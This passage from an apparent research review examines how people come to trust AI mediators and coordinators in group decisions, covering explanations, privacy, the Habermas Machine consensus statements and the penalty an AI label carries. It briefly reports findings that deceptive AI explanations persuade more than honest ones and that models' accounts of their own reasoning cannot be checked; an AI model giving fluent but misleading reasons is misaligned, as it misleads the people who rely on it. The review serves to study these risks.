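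Sources alone did better, raising accuracy to 52.6%. They increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, against 24% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% back up to 76.9%, undoing much of the benefit.

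Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some people evidently checked whether the reason supported the answer, but this comparison is less secure than the others because the contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions.

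Other work supports this, including *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), whose title states its finding. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes the explanations that language models write for other programs' predictions as "trust heuristics" (mental shortcuts) rather than decision aids. The worry is that readers take a well-written explanation as a sign of a reliable system without using what it says.

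### Reasons addressed to a group

Before language models, programs that recommended restaurants, films or trips to groups usually combined the members' ratings by a fixed rule and gave that rule as the reason for the recommendation. *Social Choice-based Explanations* (Tran, Atas and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-sentence reason for each of several rules. If the program picks the item with the highest total, the reason is that the item "achieves the highest total rating." Under the majority rule, the reason is that "most group members like it." Under "least misery," which picks the item whose lowest rating is highest, the reason is that "no group member has a real problem with it."

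Say Mara and Tom each give a Thai restaurant 5 out of 5 and Ines gives it 1, while they give a pizzeria 3, 3 and 2. The Thai restaurant has the higher total (11 against 8), and most of the group likes it. The least misery rule picks the pizzeria because its lowest rating is 2, while the Thai restaurant's is 1. The standard reason given to the group would then be that nobody has a real problem with pizza. That reason reflects the rule the program used, but it is false about Ines, who gave the pizzeria 2 out of 5.

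Tran and colleagues found that explanations citing the preferences of all or most members did best on perceived fairness, perceived consensus (whether the group would agree) and satisfaction. In repeated decisions, mentioning members who had done badly in earlier rounds also increased perceived fairness. However, participants judged each explanation together with its recommendation, so they may have liked the rule used to choose the recommendation rather than the explanation. Two later experiments, with 399 and 288 participants, separated the two by showing some people the recommendation with no explanation. People still found some rules fairer and more satisfying than others, but the explanations had no added benefit.

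Explanations did not measurably improve people's understanding of the rules behind group recommendations either. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025), 271 people studied restaurant recommendations for invented groups of five in which one member's tastes differed from the rest. They saw the recommendations with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a sentence and a bar chart. Participants then predicted recommendations for new groups, picked changes that would alter a recommendation, and looked for errors. They averaged 72% accuracy, with no significant difference between the three versions. Their own sense of how well they understood the rule also did not differ significantly between versions, and it fell once they had tried the tasks.

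Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that participants already had enough information, since everyone saw all the ratings and the group's earlier choices. This is plausible, and it limits how far the result applies to an AI mediator that hears people in private. With such a mediator, Mara does not see a table of Tom's preferences, so she cannot work out the rule unless the reason includes them.

A language model could write a fuller reason than any of these templates. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a reason based on scores is easy to follow but leaves out conflicts and compromises, which a model could describe. A reason that cites only the rule may also be incomplete. The system in *Consensus vs. Dissent* works out what each of six rules would recommend, then has a language model predict how people would rate each result for fairness, satisfaction and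 consensus. It shows the group the result with the highest predicted ratings. "It has the highest total rating" could be true of that recommendation, but the system would have chosen it because the language model predicted that people would approve of it.

Members can also write the reasons themselves. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021), an overview of the field, reports that groups were more satisfied with the final decision when a member, typically the one who had set up the task, explained the choice. The others can ask that person what they meant, and that person knows at least some of the reasons they acted on.

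### What a reason gives away

Members can check a reason only if it mentions what somebody wants, and that person may not want the others to know. Najafian, Delic and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing Privacy Concern for Explanations of Group Recommendation*, showed 114 people in 38 real groups of three an explanation that deliberately revealed private information. The reason given for recommending a cannabis café in Amsterdam was that one member, "Carol," would love it. The explanation also included the details that Carol was feeling sad and that the other two were at an LGBTQ+ bar. Participants read it with their own names filled in.

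Concern about privacy was higher in loosely connected groups, such as staff with a manager, than among friends. In written comments, 28% of people in the loosely connected groups objected to the hint about sexual orientation, compared with 5% among friends. Concern was also higher for the person in Carol's position, whose tastes differed from the others'. But the text revealed Carol's mood and fondness for cannabis, so part of that difference may come from these disclosures rather than from being in the minority. Much of what the text disclosed was also unnecessary, since a coordinator can justify choosing a café without reporting who is sad.

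Najafian, Inel and Tintarev (2020), in *Someone really wanted that song but it was not me!*, let 200 people decide what an explanation of the songs chosen for a group should show. When everyone got a song they liked, 32% kept names hidden, compared with 46% when the participant had lost out and 51% when the participant's acquaintances had. The program hid everything by default, which probably inflated all three figures but cannot explain why they differ. People seem to want more discretion when someone has lost out, which is also when that person might want a full account of the decision.

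The setting can also affect how much people disclose. In *How do people make decisions in disclosing personal information* (Najafian, Musick and colleagues, 2023), 278 people used a chatbot that helped them argue for or against a restaurant. Some had a competitive task, in which they had to win the group over, and others had to reach a joint decision. People who saw more risk to their privacy disclosed less, but only in the competitive task.

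Removing names does little to protect members' privacy in a small group. If the coordinator tells Mara, Tom and Ines that two of them asked for a morning meeting, Tom, who did not, knows that Mara and Ines did. A decision can reveal members' preferences even when no reasons are given. *DeepGroup* (2021), a system that learns from groups' past choices, could recover some preferences that individual members had concealed. It recovered more when groups had used plurality voting, which counts only first choices, than when they had used the Borda count, which gives options points based on their place in each member's ranking.

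### Whose reasons people prefer

The scheduling survey had no reasons written by people for comparison, but *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did. It used recorded arguments between people playing the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. GPT-4 and human novices each chose a moment to step in, wrote a message and justified stepping in. Another 106 people then compared the two interventions in one dispute without knowing which one was GPT-4's. They rated GPT-4's justification 7.50 out of 10 and the novice's 6.63, and 71 of the 106 thought GPT-4's intervention would be more effective.

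This is reasonable evidence that a language model writes more persuasive reasons than an untrained person does. It is weaker evidence about whether the reasons were right. The raters were onlookers with nothing at stake, and the recorded disputes had ended long before, so nobody could see whether either message would have calmed the buyer or the seller. Professional mediators might also have written better messages than the paid online volunteers did.

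People may care about how an AI reasons as well as how well it writes. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should reason as its users do. They asked 150 Americans to choose between three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. The first could not explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third explained itself accurately and reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A significant majority preferred the third in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and the allocation of medical resources. Scheduling team meetings was one of the areas where people were least likely to have a preference.

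The wording favoured the third system, since few people would object to a thoughtful, informed person. The survey also defined two of the three systems as giving accurate accounts of their reasoning, which real systems cannot yet guarantee. More than half of the participants rated truthful accounts of the actual decision process as essential or very desirable for self-driving cars and kidney allocation, but Keswani and colleagues note that nobody can reliably verify such accounts from today's language models. People who want a system to reason in a familiar way could instead get a familiar-sounding explanation and be unable to tell the difference.

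### Do reasons make trust better founded?

The case for having a coordinator give reasons rests on an argument like this one.

1. The coordinator gives a reason for each option.
2. Better options tend to come with better reasons.
3. Members can tell better reasons from worse ones and take the trouble to do so.
4. Members put more trust in options that come with better reasons.
5. So members put more trust in better options.

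The first premise is easy to satisfy, since language models give reasons whether or not anyone asks. The fourth premise has some support, because participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed less often with an answer when its explanation contradicted it.

The second premise is weaker when a language model gives the reasons. A person who has to defend a bad option may hesitate or contradict themselves, but a language model can write a smooth paragraph for almost any option. Even so, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions and none of the explanations for right answers did, so members could have used contradictions as a sign of a wrong answer.

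The third premise fails when reasons are fluent but unchecked. If members judge a reason by how well it reads, they trust whatever sounds good, and the fourth premise no longer helps. Reasons then raise trust in good and bad options alike, as happened when Theta's answers came with explanations alone.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the usual assumption that explanation comes first and makes trust possible. People may also need trust because explanation is difficult. In a group with private chats, even a diligent member soon has to rely on trust. If a coordinator showed each person the sentences about them before posting, Mara would strike out the claim that she likes early starts, but she would still have to ask Tom about the sentence on him or take the coordinator's word for it.

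## Endorsing a statement the AI wrote for the group

An AI mediator can also write a statement in the group's voice and ask the members whether they agree with it. Tessler and colleagues ran the largest early test of this with the Habermas Machine, published in *Science* in October 2024. Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This is good evidence that an AI can write text that people with different opinions will agree to, but weaker evidence that the text represents everyone fairly or that the people who agree to it have settled their dispute.

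### An election with predicted votes

In the experiments, groups of up to five people spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to privatise the National Health Service, without speaking to one another. Their written opinions averaged 65 words. For each simulated election, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, drafted sixteen candidate statements. A much smaller model predicted how each member would rank them by estimating how strongly that member would agree with each one.

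Suppose Mara, Tom and Ines use the machine to discuss lowering the voting age to 16. Mara is in favour, Tom is against, and Ines would like to try it out first. To keep the example small, the machine drafts only three statements:

- A: Lower the voting age to 16 now.
- B: Lower it for local elections first, then review the results.
- C: Keep it at 18 and teach more politics in schools.

It predicts these rankings.

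| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | A | B | C |
| Tom | C | B | A |
| Ines | B | C | A |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. B beats both A (Tom and Ines against Mara) and C (Mara and Ines against Tom) by two votes to one, so B wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model writes sixteen similar drafts.

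The model predicts members' preferences before anyone has voted. If it wrongly predicts that Ines prefers C to B, then C beats both of the others and the group receives Tom's favourite. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers what members want instead of asking them. Members vote afterwards, but their vote can't bring back a draft that the machine has already discarded. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also misread some people more often than others, for example those who don't write in standard English.

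### Preferring, endorsing and rating quality

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups. They randomly chose one member of each group as mediator, gave that person some training, and offered a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The bonuses could raise a mediator's pay by about half. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and judged them in three ways.

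| Judgment | What members considered | Result for the AI against the human |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which statement they agreed with more | 56% to 44% |
| Endorsement | Whether they personally agreed with each statement | Odds ratio 1.36 |
| Quality | How good the argument was, whatever their own opinion | Odds ratio 1.54 |

Both odds ratios are in the machine's favour. If half the members agreed with a human's statement, a ratio of 1.36 would mean that about 58% agreed with the machine's. A ratio of 1.54 would raise a 50% share to about 61%. All three differences are modest but too large to attribute to chance.

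The 56% is a share of rankings, although *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports it as a share of participants. Each group discussed four questions, so the same person could prefer the machine's statement on one question and the human's on another.

The three judgments can easily differ. If Tom has to choose between A and B, he will prefer B, because it changes less. But he may well say he personally disagrees with B, since he wants the voting age to stay at 18. He might still think that B is well argued. Mara could endorse both statements and prefer A. A preference shows only which of two texts a person likes better, and Tom may dislike both.

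Endorsement comes closest to what a group needs if it is going to put its name to a text. However, a text can also win endorsement by being vague. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, warns that a statement like "the wage should be fair" may be popular but scores poorly on quality because it commits nobody to anything. The machine did better on both endorsement and quality, so vagueness probably doesn't explain its advantage.

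Length might explain some of the machine's lead. Its statements averaged about 126 words and the mediators' about 105, even though Tessler and colleagues had tried in several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected all three judgments. In the main article, Tessler and colleagues report that the machine kept its lead in endorsement after they controlled for length, but they don't report the same for preference or quality. The endorsement result is therefore the most robust, although it has the smaller of the two odds ratios.

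### Who the machine beat, and what members knew

The mediators were ordinary participants with brief training. A professional would normally talk to the parties, ask what lies behind their positions and return with a proposal, but this format allowed none of that. The result therefore shows that the machine writes better group statements than motivated amateurs who have only a few minutes, not how it compares with a skilled mediator. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes a later experiment comparing AI mediation, human mediation and no mediation, but its human mediators are online crowd workers too.

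Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's main advantages to be speed, fairness and scale, rather than an ability to outperform human mediators. It produces a statement within seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

It is also unclear whether members knew which statement the AI wrote. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm wrote the group statements, but they do not specify in the main article whether the two statements were labeled in the comparison with humans. If they were, the 56% reflects people's opinion of AI as well as of the text. Someone wary of AI might judge its statement more harshly, while others might be too lenient. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that people who think of AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. Researchers could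 separate the two effects by showing the same texts with the labels swapped.

### Did the machine's statements seem fairer?

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, compared the two kinds of statement on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to represent the personal opinion of whoever wrote them. They saw no significant difference in whether a statement was a fair summary of the opinions, included the minority's view, or was polarising.

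In the one-page summary published with the article, however, Tessler and colleagues write that outside judges gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The closest support in the results is that the machine's statements seemed less like the writer's own opinion. That is a kind of impartiality, but it differs from fairness to the members. A mediator with no view on the voting age could still leave Tom's view out of the statement, while one who agrees with Mara could summarise it accurately. On the two questions most directly about fairness to the members, the machine did no better than amateurs, though with 155 raters the study could have missed a small difference.

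The abstract also makes the evidence look broader than it is. It attributes the preference for AI statements, and their ratings as "more informative, clear, and unbiased", to 5,734 participants, which is the total for the whole project. Only 439 people took part in the comparison with human mediators, and the clarity ratings came from the 155 outsiders.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) repeats the claim that the machine's statements scored higher for fairness, but wrongly describes all 5,734 people as a representative sample of UK residents. The representative sample was 200 people who took part in a separate online citizens' assembly.

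### What the critiques changed

Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, members chose the statement revised after their critiques over the original between 64% and 68% of the time.

Members might have preferred the revised statement only because it came later or because they had put work into it. To rule this out, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which 245 people wrote critiques as before, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on their critiques, and the difference remained after controlling for length.

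This is probably the article's most useful result about trust, because approval depended on whether the machine had used what members told it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations, by contrast, people rated justifications of right and wrong answers almost the same. But the result here is an average, so the group's ranking could still improve if the machine used four members' critiques but not Tom's.

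Tessler and colleagues tried to measure how much weight people in Tom's position had in the statements. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no". Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average. By this measure, they had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. So the critiques seem to have moved the statements towards the dissenters.

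This doesn't contradict the outside raters, because the statements they judged came from the comparison with human mediators, which had no critique stage. But the measure is rough. The positions it assigned to members' opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions members gave themselves, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation. It also captures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement could lean Tom's way without mentioning any of his reasons. The article's claim that the machine "prominently" included dissenting voices rests largely on this measure.

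### Agreeing on the words

The members' positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues calculated "group agreement" as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. After discussions with the machine, the score rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

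Group agreement did not change in a control experiment where 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation. Mediation evidently contributed to the change described above, but the AI may not have been essential. When the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, members' views converged by a similar amount. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the private form of mediation may explain the convergence.

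Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds, yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 26.9% of rounds, people preferred the group's statement even though they reported no change in their view. The AI may have expressed their view better than they had, or the statement may have been broad enough to include it.

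Statement B in the example shows how the second possibility could arise. All three members might endorse a trial in local elections followed by a review, Mara because she expects the review to recommend votes at 16 everywhere, and Tom because he expects it to end the experiment. Both endorsements are sincere, but the argument will resume at the review. Sætra raises this possibility when he asks whether the machine helps people find "a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions". He also objects that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether members came to respect or trust each other more.

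The questions may have made agreement easier. The researchers generated them with a language model and then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which may have excluded the most bitter disputes.

In the citizens' assembly, every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't move. A shared shift could result from good discussion or from steering by the machine. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but no group in the assembly discussed the questions without the machine, so nobody knows how opinion would have changed without it.

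### Approval as both target and test

Tessler and colleagues used data from 2,473 earlier participants to train the machine to produce statements that people would endorse and rank highly. They then tested it largely by asking people how much they endorsed its statements and how they ranked them. When they removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election, the part that predicts approval, contributed most to endorsement.

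This is a fair test of whether the machine can win approval, and the human mediators had the same aim because their bonuses depended on it. But each mediator wrote one statement, while the machine could discard fifteen drafts that its model predicted people would like less. A group deciding whether to trust the machine can learn more from results the machine wasn't trained to achieve, such as the convergence in members' positions and the outside ratings of fairness and of minority views. The machine had no measurable advantage on those outside ratings.

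The gap between approval and quality could widen in larger groups. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues warn that statements optimised for endorsement by many people might be short and bland. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of 1,000 opinions on two questions, and every model covered minority opinions less well than other opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and combining the tables' statements step by step, so that people can inspect the result at each level.

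### The critics and the reply

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine's design doesn't allow a discussion to end in disagreement. Members can give every statement the lowest rating, but the election still returns a winner. They also never have to defend an opinion to one another, because they only write and rate in private. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), also questions what kind of agreement such a system produces.

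In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues answer some of these criticisms, though they released a version in August 2025, before either of those two papers came out. They argue that "common ground" can mean what people accept for the sake of the conversation, without deeply believing it. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and members could then vote or negotiate. This would meet much of Palomo Hernández's objection. However, they describe the statements in the *Science* experiments as "We believe" statements, so the results may not carry over to statements that record disagreement.

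They treat Sætra's point about trust and empathy as an open empirical question. They argue that members who write in private may be more honest, but concede that a policy people support in principle may fail if those people don't trust each other. They also cite surveys from the original experiments, in which participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often reported learning about other viewpoints. But learning about a viewpoint may not build trust or empathy, since Tom could learn why Mara wants votes at 16 without thinking any better of her.

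Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the votes the model predicts so that they can check and correct them. Ines could then have told the machine that she prefers B to C. Zaghouani proposes a similar check for the text itself. The system would write the statement again without one person's contribution and identify which clauses change. Tom could then find out whether his critique had any effect and challenge a clause that misrepresents him.

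Later projects give the AI different roles. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents write and rank statements on people's behalf, to save them the time it takes to read and respond. An endorsement would then also be a prediction, so it is even more important that somebody checks it. In an experiment described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the AI helps each person think through a policy before the group meets, and tells those who want facts to look them up themselves. Groups of three, each with at least one supporter and one opponent, then discuss the policy by text and reach their own conclusions.

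## Expectations before use: what the AI label does

Tessler and colleagues asked people to judge statements they had already read, but someone deciding whether to join an AI-run discussion usually knows only that an AI will be involved. In a German survey, that information alone made people less willing to take part and led them to expect a worse discussion. The drop was modest, and it disappeared among people with favourable views of AI. In experiments that changed only the label on a text or a group member, the effect ranged from nothing measurable to an 18% loss of earnings.

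### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to trust or use an algorithm less than a person doing the same job, and algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) measures the difference as trust in the human minus trust in the algorithm. If Mara rates her trust in a human scheduler at 70 out of 100 and her trust in an AI scheduler at 55, the difference is 15, which counts as aversion. A negative difference would count as appreciation.

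Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey wrote in 2015 that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err," while Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Avoiding an algorithm is an error only if it would have done better than the alternative, so low trust in an AI coordinator may be sensible. Marking down an AI before seeing any of its work is slightly different from avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and some researchers call it an "AI penalty."

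### The German survey

*Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) provides the main evidence on group processes. It reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 adults, with quotas for age, gender, region and education to match the German population. Each person read six short task descriptions, drawn at random from twelve. The tasks were all part of an online public discussion, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions, combining opinions or checking facts. "Human moderators" performed the task in three of the descriptions and "AI tools" in the other three, with otherwise almost identical wording.

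After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated five statements about quality, including "I trust this process."

| Judgment | Above the midpoint, human | Above the midpoint, AI | Average difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% | −0.30 (−0.34 to −0.26) |
| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% | −0.29 (−0.32 to −0.26) |

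The survey produced about 11,000 ratings, so the intervals are narrow and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But 0.30 points is small compared with the differences between people. Those who most enjoyed hard thinking were about 1.2 points more interested than those who least enjoyed it, whether a human or an AI ran the discussion. The AI label reduced the number of interested people by roughly one sixth compared with a human-run discussion.

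People were especially wary of AI for summarising, highlighting and mapping arguments and for combining opinions, which are the tasks an AI mediator performs. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising because they consider AI less suited to checking facts than to processing arguments. Perhaps people think a machine can look up facts but might leave somebody out when it summarises what everyone wants.

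The researchers also asked the 761 people with little or no interest in at least one AI-run format to explain why. Of these, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Two features of the design may have affected the size of the penalty. Everyone saw both kinds of description, so people could guess that the researchers were comparing humans with AI, and some may have exaggerated their preference. Expressing interest also didn't commit anyone to taking part, since nobody received an invitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest offering people a real invitation and observing who accepts.

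### For whom the penalty disappears

Respondents also rated AI's benefits and risks for society in areas such as the economy, election campaigns and national security. Other questions measured how much they attributed human qualities to AI, for instance whether they agreed that an AI can have a unique personality.

All three attitudes changed the penalty, and the published coefficients allow a rough calculation of how much. On the 1-to-7 scale, the difference in interest between an AI-run and a human-run discussion is about

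−0.30 + 0.07 × (*B* − 3.76) − 0.13 × (*R* − 4.58) + 0.10 × (*H* − 3.18)

where *B* is the person's rating of AI's benefits, *R* is their rating of its risks, and *H* is how human they think AI can be. The numbers in brackets are the sample averages, so someone with average views has a penalty of 0.30. For someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three, the result is about +0.12, a slight preference for AI. For someone equally far in the other direction it is about −0.72.

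People's views of AI's risks affect the penalty more than their views of its benefits. A person who gives AI's benefits the top rating but is otherwise average still has a small penalty of 0.07. A person with average views of the benefits has no penalty if they rate the risks at about 2.3 or lower. People who used AI more often were slightly more willing to join an AI-run discussion, but they didn't expect it to be any better. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

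Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" because the penalty depends on people's views of AI, whereas the familiar gaps in participation follow education or social background. An assembly could therefore match the population on age and education and still have too few AI sceptics. Organisers would not learn this from a satisfaction survey, since the people who stayed away would not fill it in.

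### Acceptance fell as generative AI spread

Attitudes also change over time. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues compared surveys of the Swiss population from before and after ChatGPT's release, one of 1,514 people in early 2022 and one of 1,488 in mid-2023. Averaged over seven kinds of decision, the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share saying that only a human should decide rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven kinds (the paper gives both numbers).

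Six of the seven are decisions about one person: setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing someone for a job interview, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. The seventh is detecting fake news on a social network. None involves a group deciding something for itself.

The answer closest to an AI coordinator is that a human should decide with advice from an AI. Support for that answer fell from 42.1% to 40.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. Consistent with this, an earlier German experiment by Starke and Lünich, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people saw AI in public administration as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. The Swiss figures are therefore weak evidence that people have turned against AI that only proposes options.

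The figures are also more than three years old, and only 45% of the second sample had ever tried ChatGPT. The two surveys cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because many other things happened between them.

### The same text under a different label

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers show people the same material and change only who supposedly produced it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes such a test, in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people's views of the policy changed or how accurate they found the message.

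*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, in an experiment with a representative British sample, that an AI label on an article about a policy made the article seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but didn't significantly change support for the policy. If the same happens in groups, a member might think less of a summary because an AI wrote it and still accept the option it recommends. Ratings of the summary would then poorly predict what the group will accept.

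Hiding the label might raise ratings. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), Petrova reports that players in games between people showed less trust and fairness when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure. However, participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) liked comments with no stated source least, and strongly preferred comments labeled "human" or "human with AI assistance".

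### A group member with an AI label

Labels can also affect how people treat one another. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 people played a game in groups of four, each made up of three humans and a computer program. The researchers labelled the program a human in some groups and an AI in others. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Players got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they put in, so each player earned more by keeping tokens, but the group earned most if everyone put in everything.

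The label made almost no difference. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens, and the 90% interval excluded differences of 5 or more. Ratings of trust, fairness and group cohesion did not differ significantly either, although players with an "AI" in the group felt slightly less need to do what the others expected.

This is weaker evidence about trust in AI than it seems. The ratings covered the whole group, including two real people. Players saw only the total in the pot, so they could not tell what the labelled player had done, and contributions were similar even when the program gave nothing. The test that ruled out a meaningful difference applied only to contributions, so the study could have missed a small difference in trust.

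Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found that being presented as AI put players at a clear disadvantage when players could see each other's moves. Three players had to divide 12 points, and any two could agree on a split and leave out the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen presented some of them to their opponents as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned £0.73 per round on average, compared with £0.88 for players presented as human. They received lower opening offers and were part of fewer final agreements (83.5% against 88.2%). The gap didn't noticeably shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

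The results probably differ partly because players in the bargaining game could treat the "AI" worse by offering it less or leaving it out, whereas everyone in the other game received the same share of the pot. The 18% loss also may not apply to a coordinator that works for the whole group, since it doesn't compete with the members for the same money.

The bargaining result is more directly relevant to systems such as Habermolt, in which AI agents represent the members. When some of Godazgar and colleagues' participants read that the AI players might be acting on behalf of people, the gap was £0.148, about as large as the £0.160 gap when the AI supposedly acted for itself. Players with the AI label also earned less in deals that all three players had accepted, so unanimous agreement doesn't show that everybody got equal terms.

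### Why expectation and experience differ

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say that their result contradicts the Habermas Machine experiments, in which members preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time, but both results can be true. The German participants compared an imagined AI with imagined moderators, and probably pictured competent ones. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the AI's statements were compared with those of amateurs who had a few minutes to write. The questions also differed, and people may prefer an AI's text but still not want to join a discussion that an AI runs.

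Several other explanations are possible, and each needs its own test.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| People who dislike AI stay away, so only the others give ratings | Include people who would have declined, and compare their ratings |
| The AI's work is better than people expect | Show AI and human texts, each under both labels |
| A new tool is interesting at first | Repeat the ratings over several weeks |
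| "AI tools" is too abstract to judge | Ask again after showing people one sample of the output |

Self-selection alone probably doesn't explain the preference for the machine's statements. Suppose the AI label had kept away one in six potential participants, as in Germany. Those people would have had to choose the human's statement more than 80% of the time to bring the machine's overall share down from 56% to 50%. Self-selection is a bigger problem for mildly favourable ratings from volunteers, such as those in the scheduling survey.

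Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested self-selection, though for emotional support and not group decisions. They asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one and told them which. People who had wanted the AI rated it well above a human partner, while those who had wanted a human rated the two about equally on most measures. The ratings differed in this way even though the AI's replies to both groups scored as equally empathetic on an automated check. If group decisions work the same way, volunteers will rate an AI coordinator higher than a whole team will when its manager has switched the coordinator on.

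Using the AI still changed people's minds, including those who had wanted a human. After the five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. That makes novelty a less likely explanation for the shift, at least for this use.

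Experience with an AI does not always reduce people's distrust of it. Judging by its title, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, found that it can. But Scientific American describes an earlier experiment in which people kept distrusting a partner they knew was a bot, even though its strategy was better than people's at getting human partners to cooperate. The bargaining penalty also lasted for all ten rounds.

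*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) is a useful starting point for a study of coordinators because it measured expectation and experience in the same people. Students preparing for a simulated roommate dispute rated their trust in a mediator before and after talking to an AI or a human for eight to ten minutes. But only 20 students talked to the AI and 18 to the human. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the German penalty on quality, requires nearly 400 people per condition.

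A larger version of the study could send real invitations to a representative sample, mention an AI in half of them, and record who accepts. The researchers could then pay some of those who declined, chosen at random, to attend anyway. They could also vary the mediator and its label separately, and bring the same groups back several times. Labelling an AI's work as human would deceive participants, so the researchers would need to explain the deception afterwards.

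## Accepting a decision that went against you

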